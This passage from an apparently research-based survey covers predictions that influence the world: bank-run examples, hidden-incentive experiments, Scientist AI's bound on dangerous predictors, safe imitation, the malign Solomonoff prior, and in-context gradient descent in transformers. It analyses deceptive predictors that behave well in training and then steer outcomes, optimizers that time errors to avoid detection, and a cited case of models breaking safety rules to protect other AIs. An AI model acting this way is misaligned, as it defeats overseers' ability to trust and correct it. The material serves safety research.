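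Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother bank example in which reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small gradient steps lead to a nearby accurate report if a small change in the report moves the true probability by less than that change. At 60%, a small change moves the true probability by about 1.2 times as much, so training drifts away from 60% towards 10% or 90%.

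Sometimes no accurate report exists. In an example that Farina and Perdomo take from earlier work, a model reports a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the number is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on each new outcome makes the report alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo address this by letting the developers pick at random among the models that training has produced. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that training reaches a stable mixture, however predictions influence the world, as long as the training method does about as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. Gradient descent does this for many standard losses.

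This is somewhat reassuring, because it means common ways of retraining have no built-in tendency to look for a world that is easier to predict. But a stable prediction can still be harmful. In the bank example, announcing 0.9 is stable, and a model that happened to start above 0.5 would keep causing runs without ever comparing them with the alternative.

Other training methods do favour the lowest loss overall. Treutlein and Hudson mention policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning that strengthens whichever sampled outputs scored well, and methods that average the scores for each possible report and pick the best. With either, the score for announcing 0.9 includes the effect of the announcement. For yes-or-no predictions, *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds that minimizing the influenced loss leads a developer to deploy different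 predictions and changes how the data develop. It also finds that these effects build up as the developer deploys more models.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Developers can also reward influence without intending to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this in some very small systems. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve the system's score but the training method doesn't lead the system to learn it.

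Their simplest test has no inputs. The predictor is two adjustable numbers, its guesses for two targets. The first target always varies around zero with a variance of 1. The second is sometimes exactly zero and sometimes varies around zero. If the guess for the first target is above 0.5, the second target will be exactly zero in the next round. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for the current round is zero for both. Raising the first guess to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss but removes all uncertainty about the second target in the next round.

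With ordinary gradient descent, the guess stayed near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners whose guess was already above 0.5 could score better, so the method copied them. With large populations and short intervals, the final learners often made the bad guess that kept the other target easy to predict.

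The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round, but an agent that always defects gets −1/2 each round, whereas one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to ignore future rewards, so it should have learned to defect. A simple policy-gradient method did, but adding population-based training often produced cooperation, even when the method compared the learners after every step and so never added up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and that earlier cooperation raises its current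 reward.

A third method, Q-learning, failed without any population. It keeps an estimate of the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Since the agent mostly repeats its last move, its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting from rounds that followed defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled on cooperating most of the time. The experimenters had started it in the state that follows cooperation, with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this starting point, it always learned to defect.

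Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that any investment in the future benefits a different learner. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and very frequent copying, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The Q-learning agents stopped cooperating in all runs.

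The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news site. A small network predicted which of ten kinds of article a user would click. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The additional change from population-based training appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%.

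These learners never forecast the effects of their outputs, and the predictor in the simplest test couldn't have, since it was only two numbers. The training method made the comparison by copying whichever learners had ended up in easier worlds. The experiments show that an outer layer of selection can reward influence on the world even if each learner's own updates don't. They provide little evidence about whether a network would meet the three conditions for ranking outcomes. Similar selection could happen in practice if a company kept whichever version of a deployed model had the most predictable users. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing their predictor by what happens after deployment.

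*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later treated context swapping as one of several ways to remove an agent's incentive to influence a chosen part of the world. All of these methods train the agent as if something other than its own behaviour had determined the state of that part.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Researchers had already argued about whether predictors would favour self-fulfilling predictions by default. In 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a machine that predicts everything and the people who worry about what it might do. John_Maxwell replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that such a machine would probably not look for self-fulfilling predictions unless someone built it to, and offered $100 to anyone who could explain clearly how it might still go wrong.

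His reason is that current learning algorithms don't treat data about themselves specially. A predictor may model a device called the Predict-O-Matic, just as it models the weather, without treating that device as itself. He compares the predictor with a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column will make investors sell, which would make it wrong, and looks for a column that will remain true once people have read it. A program that only turns inputs into predictions doesn't perform that additional search.

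Hubinger disagreed in the comments, arguing that a network whose training data describe it needs a model of how it predicts, as well as the machinery that makes the predictions. Using the same machinery for both is simpler than storing the same information twice, so a preference for simple networks should lead the network to identify itself with its model of itself. Maxwell answered that the training data usually contain nothing about the network. This answer is less convincing for language models, whose training text includes a lot of writing about language models.

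Lukas Finnveden thought he and Maxwell disagreed because they had different training set-ups in mind. Maxwell was imagining a fixed set of situations and outcomes, while Finnveden was imagining a machine that predicts the future and gets its loss when the future arrives. Finnveden expected that a machine able to find self-fulfilling predictions would do best in that set-up. He agreed that a model trained only on data it can't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't look for such predictions. Treutlein and Hudson's results support his expectation for reinforcement learning, but ordinary gradient descent settles on an accurate report near its starting point and doesn't search for the best one.

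Predictions can still push the world in one direction without anyone choosing it. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, gave an example with two possible outcomes. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect, estimates how often A occurs, and predicts A with that frequency. If it starts by predicting A 80% of the time and retrains on each new batch of outcomes, that rate falls to 79.2%, then 78.4%, and to about 29% after a hundred rounds. Eventually it always predicts B. Demski described something similar with a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts. The person's behavior becomes more regular, and the machine's next prediction becomes more confident. In his view, the machine and the person together carry out an optimization that neither performs alone.

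### Steering that never shows in training

Training on a fixed record removes any reward for steering the world, but a capable network might still steer it after training. One argument for this danger is that a series of possible fixes each have a problem.

If a system's objective is accuracy itself and its task is to predict what a camera will record, the most accurate policy is to take control of the camera and feed it a blank image forever. One fix is to ask the system what would have happened if it had only ever given an empty answer, and to give it an objective that depends only on the current prediction. Such a system is called a counterfactual oracle. But it might affect the world through routes other than its answers, for example by using its own computations to interfere with the computer it runs on. Writing an objective that forbids every such route seems infeasible.

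The next fix is offline training. Developers train the network by gradient descent on a data set instead of trying to write down the objective, and they never act on the network's outputs during training. The network can't manipulate people during training, so it has no opportunity to learn how. This deals with the earlier problems.

The argument's proponent sees two remaining problems and offers no fix for either. First, a sufficiently general predictor will represent the fact that people act on its predictions once it is in use. Like the process that Cohen and Hutter described, it has learned to choose computations that make it more accurate. When it gains new abilities, such as obtaining more computing power, the natural extension is to use those for accuracy too. Second, the learned objective may not be accuracy at all, especially if the network's abilities go far beyond those it had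 for most of its training. The proponent considers this a reasonable default expectation but is much less sure of it than of a theorem.

A critic replied that gradient descent would remove the steering before it fully formed. Suppose part of the network begins choosing worse predictions to make later ones easier. The loss rises immediately, so the updates weaken that part. If the model's predictions influence its training data, some training methods would also give that part credit for the easier predictions that followed, but nothing offsets the penalty when the data is fixed.

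The proponent answered that a model that was good at steering the world would never incur the penalty. While the network is weak, it doesn't know how to affect the world, so it just predicts. By the time it knows how, it would behave like the deceptive agent on Hubinger and colleagues' list and predict well until training ended.

The critic responded that training has to pass through imperfect steerers to reach this perfect one. An imperfect steerer will sometimes mistake training for real use and give a prediction intended to influence the world, and the updates will then weaken whatever produced it. Learning not to plan this way seems easier than learning to plan without ever making that mistake. A network that predicts normally in training and shows only a picture of a paperclip afterwards would also have a perfect training loss, but nobody expects training to produce it.

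The two also disagreed about models whose outputs influence their own training data. The critic suggested that gradient descent pushes towards a small gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss any model could have had on the same data, which is close to what Farina and Perdomo's notion of stability measures. The proponent pointed out that a model could close this gap by filling its input channel with random noise, since no other model could then do better. The critic agreed but thought that training would not produce such a model. A model with almost random inputs could either add more noise or get better at predicting the little pattern that remained. Gradient descent rewards only the better prediction, so it would move the model away from adding noise.

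The critic seems to have the better case about how steering would begin, because each early step towards it raises the loss on a fixed record and brings no benefit. The objection is weaker if a network learns to forecast the effects of outputs for other reasons. Predicting text about politicians or central bankers, for example, requires forecasting the effects of their statements. A network could learn to do this without any penalty and apply it to its own outputs only when it was in use. Training on the fixed record would then neither encourage nor discourage that last step, and whether the network took it would depend on how it generalises.

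Researchers could study that last step on a small scale. They could train a network on records of many banks where other forecasters' announcements had caused or prevented runs, so that it learned how customers react. They could then tell the network that the newspaper will publish its answer for a new bank, and see whether it announces 0.2 or 0.9. If it consistently chose the more predictable future, even when it had to exaggerate to bring that future about, it would be ranking outcomes although training had never rewarded it for doing so. A single answer of 0.9 would be weak evidence of this, since that answer is accurate.

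A network might also start to steer because it mistakes correlation for causation. Recognising that an advertising break is starting helps a network predict the next frame of a television programme, and also implies a great deal about the next few minutes. A predictor may therefore estimate long stretches of the future in order to predict one word. Suppose it gives a headline a high probability, then predicts that outputting the headline will cause a panic. It should raise its estimate of a panic and leave the headline's probability unchanged. But if it has learned which things occur together and not which cause which, it might lower the headline's probability because panics are rare in its data. It would then be choosing its output partly by the expected effects, favouring futures that look ordinary. A predictor with good causal knowledge would probably make the correct adjustment more often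 than not, but a loss that never tests it on the effects of its own outputs does not directly train it to do so.

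## Formal guarantees for predictors and imitators

Training on a fixed record might produce a network that steers the world, even if the training never rewards it for doing so. Some researchers have tried to prove how unlikely this is, or how far a learner's actions can drift from those of the person it copies. Their theorems cover systems that differ a good deal from today's language models. Both kinds of system approximate an ideal reasoner that weights a huge range of hypotheses by how well they explain the data, so it also matters whether such a reasoner would be safe.

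### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, whose core is a disinterested predictor. The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which gives more weight to causal models of the world that have short descriptions and explain a fixed data set well. The predictor takes no actions. A separate program, the scaffold, proposes actions and decides which answers to release, using explicit rules that people can audit.

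Before training, software converts every source into a statement that is either true or false. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that someone made a claim. For example, a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The data set records that the society made this claim and leaves open whether it is true.

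An ordinary language model lowers its loss by imitating how people write. The Scientist AI predictor has to explain why people wrote what they did, and it is trained to consider the truth of a claim as one possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the main explanations, because one fact about a chemical can account for statements by many chemists. They list this as an assumption that experiments should test. They also give requirements for the labelling software but no finished algorithm.

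Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the weight updates and the choice between saved versions of the predictor must not favour a version because of what its answers would cause after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. In the bank-run example, it could estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper announced 0.2 and the chance if the newspaper announced 0.9. Training would treat each announcement as an outside intervention and send no learning signal back through it. Since both announcements would be accurate, the scaffold would choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

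Bengio and colleagues formalise this requirement as a symmetry. If relabelling future events leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability the predictor releases for "up" becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every prediction in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone would allow a predictor to push the number toward any value. A predictor that keeps the symmetry between up and down and favours "up" at 3 must favour "down" equally strongly at −3. It therefore can't drive the number to 5 from every starting point. It could still drive the number to 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training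 process, because a half-trained predictor will make errors that break it.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The theorem concerns a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of harm, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the predictor estimates the probability of harm as 0.001 if the scaffold withholds the answer and 0.002 if the scaffold releases it. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a scaffold with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

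Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The ideal posterior is the judge of how much they rise. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss and define two quantities:

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
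- *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The theorem is that, at every step *t* of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor at step } t) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To see why, suppose 70% of training runs are in a band where one random predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training has made that fraction 1,000 times larger. The other 30% are in a band where the initial fraction was one in ten billion and training has made it 10 times larger. The chance of a dangerous predictor is 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.7 in a million. The theorem multiplies the larger initial fraction by the larger growth factor, which gives an upper limit of one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the limit would be 1, which gives no protection.

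The proof is only this averaging step, so the safety case depends on both quantities being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but have not measured them, and write that neither can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them gives little information about the low-loss bands where training ends up. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

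Their argument about *R*_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a harm that requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure does depend on it, though. If a single flaw, such as a general failure to notice gradual harm, caused all the errors, the fraction could be close to one in a hundred.

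A learned optimizer is such a mechanism, because one objective could produce all the errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the errors, the predictor must underrate harm consistently across many questions, which raises its loss. They add that it gains nothing by manipulating future data, because the training data is fixed. The predictor can also answer by listing the statements its conclusion depends on and giving each a probability. A hidden optimizer would then have to reveal its aims in those statements or give inconsistent probabilities, which the loss penalizes. They concede that a network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. Their reply gives good reason to think that training would penalize a steering optimizer on the questions it covers, but less reason to think that such optimizers are rare among networks with the same loss.

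The argument about *C*_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. But training regularly finds rare networks, as the experiment with four-digit sums showed. Useful abilities and harmful coordination might also be correlated. Bengio and colleagues propose testing, within a band, whether quantities that influence training, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous on some proxy measure.

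They also say the theorem doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, misuse, attacks through hostile questions, agents built around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the ideal posterior may miss it too. Small increases in risk can also add up over many answers. Twenty answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 could all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects added, the odds would be about 7.4 times higher. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume, or check for each deployment, that even the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail.

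### How far language models meet the conditions

Ordinary pretraining partly meets the consequence-invariance requirement, since the loss on a fixed record doesn't depend on what a prediction causes. It doesn't meet the labelling requirement, because the model learns from raw text in which people state their wishes and try to persuade one another. The model lowers its loss by continuing that text as they would, so it could pick up the human drives, such as self-preservation, that worry Bengio and colleagues.

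Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that this could explain some current misbehaviour, especially misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task. Their example is a model that breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. They don't test this explanation against other possible causes, such as later reinforcement learning.

The later stages of training move further from the design. Preference training rewards an answer for its effect on the person judging it, which consequence-invariant training rules out. Bengio and colleagues don't start their predictor from an existing language model, although they think an experiment that did so could show whether their training method makes a model safer.

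### An imitator that asks for help

A guarantee for an imitator can compare it directly with the demonstrator it copies. Earlier theory usually assumed that the environment restarts, which undoes the effects of any mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) dropped that assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps learning while it acts and can hand any decision to the demonstrator.

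The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. After each action by the demonstrator, it moves weight towards the models that gave that action a high probability. It then takes seriously every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets. For each possible action *a*, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and it asks for help with whatever probability is left over:

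$$p_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{m}\, p_m(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a p_{\text{imitator}}(a)$$

Here *m* ranges over the models it takes seriously and θ is the probability of asking.

In the example of the route-giver and the gated yard, suppose the imitator is considering two models of drivers. The first predicts that drivers follow the shortest line on the map, and assigns probability 0.9 to the yard and 0.1 to the road. The second predicts that drivers keep to public roads, and assigns 0 to the yard and 1 to the road. The imitator then chooses the yard with probability 0 and the road with probability 0.1, and asks the driver the remaining 90% of the time. When the driver takes the road, the weight of the shortest-line model falls by a factor of ten relative to the other.

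If the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator considers plausible, the lowest probability these models give an action can't exceed the true one. When the imitator asks the demonstrator to act, the demonstrator acts as usual. So at each step, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, where θ is the probability that the imitator asks. If θ were at most 10% at each of 100 steps, an event that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of one in a billion would have a probability of at most 1.1¹⁰⁰ in a billion, or about one in 73,000. An event that the demonstrator would never cause remains impossible. These limits hold only if the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

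For the imitator to be useful, asking must also become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the prior weight of the true model. The imitator may keep asking forever, but the probability has to shrink. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the set that the imitator takes seriously is at most α/*w*, so α must be much smaller than *w*.

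Their main theorem combines these results. Let *p* be the probability of some event over *t* steps with the demonstrator acting. Then the probability that the event happens with the imitator acting, and the true model stays in the set throughout, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

This limit goes to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, *w* = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 100 steps, *s* is about 5 × 10¹¹, and the limit falls below 1 only when *p* is under roughly 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. The theorem shows that a limit exists in a world without restarts, but the limit is too loose for an engineer to use.

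The limits also weaken quickly when the true model's prior weight *w* is small. Because α has to shrink along with *w*, the limit on asking grows with the fourth power of 1/*w*, so a prior weight ten times smaller makes it 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and suggest letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, which would usually raise the true model's weight.

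Their imitator did much better than the theorem guarantees in a toy simulation of a travel agency with three clients. At each step, at most one client wanted a restaurant recommendation, and the demonstrator made four random yes-or-no choices about the restaurant, with probabilities specific to that client. The imitator had about half a million candidate models of the demonstrator. A client quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. With equal prior weights on all the models, *s* in this simulation would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

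The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be on the list of models. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in many settings, and they can't offer general guidance on choosing α. A language model meets none of these conditions. It is one network with one set of probabilities, and it doesn't ask the person it is imitating to choose the next word. Engineers can approximate the method by training several imitators and asking for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in restarting environments where this made imitators more robust. But networks trained on the same data may share a mistake, in which case they would agree and not ask for help.

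Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to become more capable than those people. They think a predictor could go further by predicting what people more capable than any in its data would write, but it would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do.

None of this prevents internal search. The best model of a chess player may be a program that searches through moves, and the theorem would allow the imitator to use it. The theorem limits the chance that the imitator's actions lead to events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had been acting.

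### Agents inside the hypotheses

Cohen and colleagues' list of models could include every program that runs reasonably fast, with more weight on shorter ones. The most general version is the Solomonoff prior, which includes every program that prints a string of symbols, however long it takes to run. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. The ideal predictor predicts the next symbol by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that match the data so far.

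The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even this ideal predictor might be unsafe. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu illustrates the argument with an imaginary programming language in which a programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it, which makes any safety features of the outer language irrelevant.

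A short program for predicting what someone will type next might simulate a different universe with simple laws. If intelligent beings evolved there, they could work out that someone's prior included a short program simulating their universe. They could then simulate our world, predict it accurately to increase their program's weight, and give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it. If the shortest program containing such beings were 10 bits shorter than the shortest honest program, it would have 1,024 times the weight and would almost completely determine the prediction.

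Xu estimates that specifying a suitable universe might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes. The Game of Life, a simple grid world in which complicated patterns can develop, takes about 6 bytes in one programming language. He allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for reading out the predictions. He guesses that the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. These are rough guesses, and the relevant comparison is with the length of whatever honest program predicts equally well.

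One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns bad must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly. Xu answers that the change doesn't need to be written into the program, because it follows from the goals of the beings inside. A stronger objection is that the beings can't observe which events in their universe the program outputs as predictions, so they can't aim their influence. Defenders reply that the beings could try many likely places with little effort, and that a program that simply predicts correctly also needs many bits to pick out one camera on one planet.

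Critics also object that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so simulated beings could not work out precisely how anyone would use it. A practical version would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is very slow. Defenders answer that rough knowledge could be enough, just as an expert can learn to influence a government without building a copy of it. This reply addresses the objection about exact calculation better than the one about speed.

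*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why a former sceptic now takes the argument more seriously. The sceptic had thought that if an ideal reasoner believed it might be in a simulation, people should believe this too, so there was no attack. Discussions with other researchers revealed a flaw in the ideal. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. Under this prior, the data could have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor on an inhabited planet. Beings who want to influence decisions would simulate only places with decision makers, so a hypothesis that the data comes from their simulation can leave out much of that specification.

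The former sceptic still lists many requirements for the other universe. It must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care a great deal about influencing other universes. These beings may also have to coordinate with rivals, and the hypothesis that involves them loses weight as time passes without any interference. The former sceptic ends the essay by guessing that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice" and doubting whether the question matters for AI safety at all. It seems reasonable to leave the ideal case there, since nobody can calculate the weights that would decide it.

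Cohen and colleagues' rule of using the lowest probability gives some protection against models that contain scheming beings. Such a model can make the imitator ask for help more often, but it can't raise the imitator's own probability of choosing a harmful action above the demonstrator's as long as the imitator still considers the true model. Bengio and colleagues argue that their ideal posterior can include a malicious agent in its explanations without being one. If that explanation had a lot of weight, people could find it by asking for explanations, and the predictor would report a high risk of harm. This works if the hypothesis describes the agent openly, but in Xu's scenario the beings inside the program choose its answers, including its answer about harm.

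### From the ideal to trained networks

The literal version of the argument doesn't apply to networks trained by gradient descent, because they don't compare all possible programs and a forward pass has too few steps to simulate a universe in which life evolves. Xu discusses a similar constraint proposed as a remedy for the ideal predictor, which is to penalize programs that take a long time to run. He thinks this might reduce the problem but not necessarily remove it, because a fast program can search for another program to do the predicting.

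The part of the argument that carries over is the more general claim that a simple mechanism that predicts well might contain something with its own goals, which might predict well only while doing so served those goals. This is the deceptive agent from Hubinger and colleagues' list, but it does not depend on other universes. Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, saying that fitting one implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalize in ways that people don't endorse. A review in the comments on Xu's post argues that the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what other universes might contain. The reviewer warns against relying on a lack of that ability, since more capable systems might have it. The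 argument is therefore a reason to study how current networks generalize, but only weak evidence that any of them contains such an agent.

Proofs that a predictor is accurate wouldn't rule out such a model either. In a discussion of the former sceptic's essay, one commenter pointed out that a practical version of the ideal predictor, with limits on the length and running time of its programs, still has a limit on its total prediction error. Another replied that a learned optimizer could stay within this limit and choose when to make its errors. Suppose the limit were 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds about 10 bits to the total, so the predictor could make about a hundred such errors. A single one might be enough to affect the outcome if someone relied on it for an important decision.

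Average loss has the same weakness in a language model. If a network's loss were 10 higher on one token in a billion, its average loss would rise by only 0.00000001. Gradient descent would still push against the errors that occurred during training, but a developer watching the average would not notice them.

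## Experiments in which prediction training yields a learning algorithm

Researchers can sometimes work out what procedure a small network runs, which can't be determined from its average loss. They train the network on artificial data whose rule they know, then compare its answers and weights with those of a known algorithm. Several such experiments have found that training on prediction alone can produce a network that learns a rule from its input while its weights stay fixed, then uses the rule to predict what comes next.

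Language models show a similar ability, called in-context learning. When a prompt contains a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task, a model can often solve the next one.

### One step of gradient descent, computed by attention

The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained appeared to fit a table of numbers Φ to the sequence they were reading. Before examining the trained networks, the researchers worked out on paper how a transformer could do this. Gradient descent starts from some table Φ₀ and shifts it in the direction that reduces the squared error on the sequence so far. One step of size η gives

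$$\Phi_1 = \Phi_0 + \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} (s_{t'+1} - \Phi_0 s_{t'})\, s_{t'}^{\top}$$

The part in brackets is the error that Φ₀ makes on an earlier observation. The network never has to write out Φ₁, because all it needs is the prediction that Φ₁ makes from the latest observation:

$$\Phi_1 s_t = \Phi_0 s_t + \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \eta\,(s_{t'+1} - \Phi_0 s_{t'})\,(s_{t'} \cdot s_t)$$

A transformer can compute this sum with attention, which lets one position in a sequence use information from earlier ones. The current position produces a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier position produces a key and a value. The network adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Here the query is the latest observation, each key is an earlier observation, and each value is the error that Φ₀ made there, multiplied by the step size. The network therefore corrects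 its first guess using the errors it would have made on similar observations.

For example, suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, so each number is half the one before. The network starts from Φ₀ = 0, which predicts 0 at every step, and uses a step size of 0.01. The query is 2, so the match with the first observation is 8 × 2 = 16 and the match with the second is 4 × 2 = 8. The errors are 4 and 2, and multiplying them by the step size gives values of 0.04 and 0.02. The weighted sum is 16 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.8. Fitting the table directly gives the same answer, because one step moves Φ from 0 to 0.4, and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The correct answer is 1, and a second step would move Φ to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96.

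The match is exact only when attention is simplified to use its raw scores as weights and each position already holds the current observation, the previous one and the first guess.

Extra layers could take extra steps, but each position can read only the positions before it. By the second layer, every earlier position has corrected its guess using a shorter stretch of the sequence, so the errors no longer come from one shared table. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the layers are better used to transform the latest observation gradually, so that a single step at the end lands close to the best-fitting table. In the halving example, this amounts to using the right step size, 1/80, where 80 is the sum of the squares of 8 and 4, and one such step moves Φ straight to 0.5. When each observation consists of several numbers, the right step size differs by direction, and the network needs several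 layers to approximate it.

### What the trained networks do

The researchers then trained transformers on simulated sequences, using only the error in predicting the next observation as the loss. Some systems were linear, some were nonlinear, and some had partly hidden states.

The evidence is strongest for the smallest networks. A trained network with one layer of simplified attention carried out the one-step algorithm almost exactly, and training also set the step size and the starting table. In deeper networks of the same type, a formula with 16 adjustable numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 trained weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

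Standard transformers are harder to interpret. In a network with seven attention layers, prediction error fell as the sequence grew in almost the same way as it did for seven steps of the algorithm on paper. This agreement is informative because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to resemble the network. Probes, which are small classifiers or predictors trained on a network's internal activations, also found the information the algorithm requires. After the first layer, each position contained the previous observation as well as its own, and deeper layers held steadily better estimates of the next observation. The probe results are weaker evidence for the explanation than the match in the one-layer weights, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

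A network might instead find the most similar earlier observation and copy whatever followed it. Copying gets much worse as observations contain more numbers, while a fitted table gets only slightly worse. Copying also needs attention to concentrate sharply on one position. Replacing attention layers with the simplified kind barely changed performance for observations with many numbers, except in the first layer, where the network gathers neighbouring observations together.

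The fitting procedure also worked on a task the networks had never trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them inputs and answers from a regression problem, followed by a new input. Predictions improved with more examples, but less than they could have, because the networks paired every item with the next one, as they had learned to do with sequences. In a list of *n* examples, this adds *n* − 1 false pairs, each linking one example's answer to the next example's unrelated input. As examples were added, the false pairs also made the error rise briefly before it fell, which happens in large language models too.

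The network's treatment of the false pairs is a mild case of a learned objective that differs from the task. In training, every pair of neighbouring items was a genuine example, so minimizing the error on all of them was correct. The regression problem included false pairs, but the network still minimized the error on every pair.

The network has therefore learned an objective, but the objective covers only items already in the prompt, so the network does not rank outcomes in the world. A fault in the objective can produce a badly fitted model, but it would not lead the network to influence anyone.

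Researchers have also proved that training can find weights that implement this algorithm, not just that such weights exist. The proof covers a single layer of simplified attention, which learns to predict sequences in which each item is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, *x*(*t*+1) = *W* *x*(*t*). If the data satisfy a certain condition, training by gradient descent with very small steps produces a network that estimates *W* from the prompt with one gradient step, then uses the estimate to predict the next item. The network recovers the true distribution only if the data also satisfy a stronger condition. If the first condition fails, training generally produces a network that does something other than plain gradient descent.

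### Whether large language models do the same

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that a similar process might underlie in-context learning in large language models. The 2026 paper *Context Collapse* presents two explanations.

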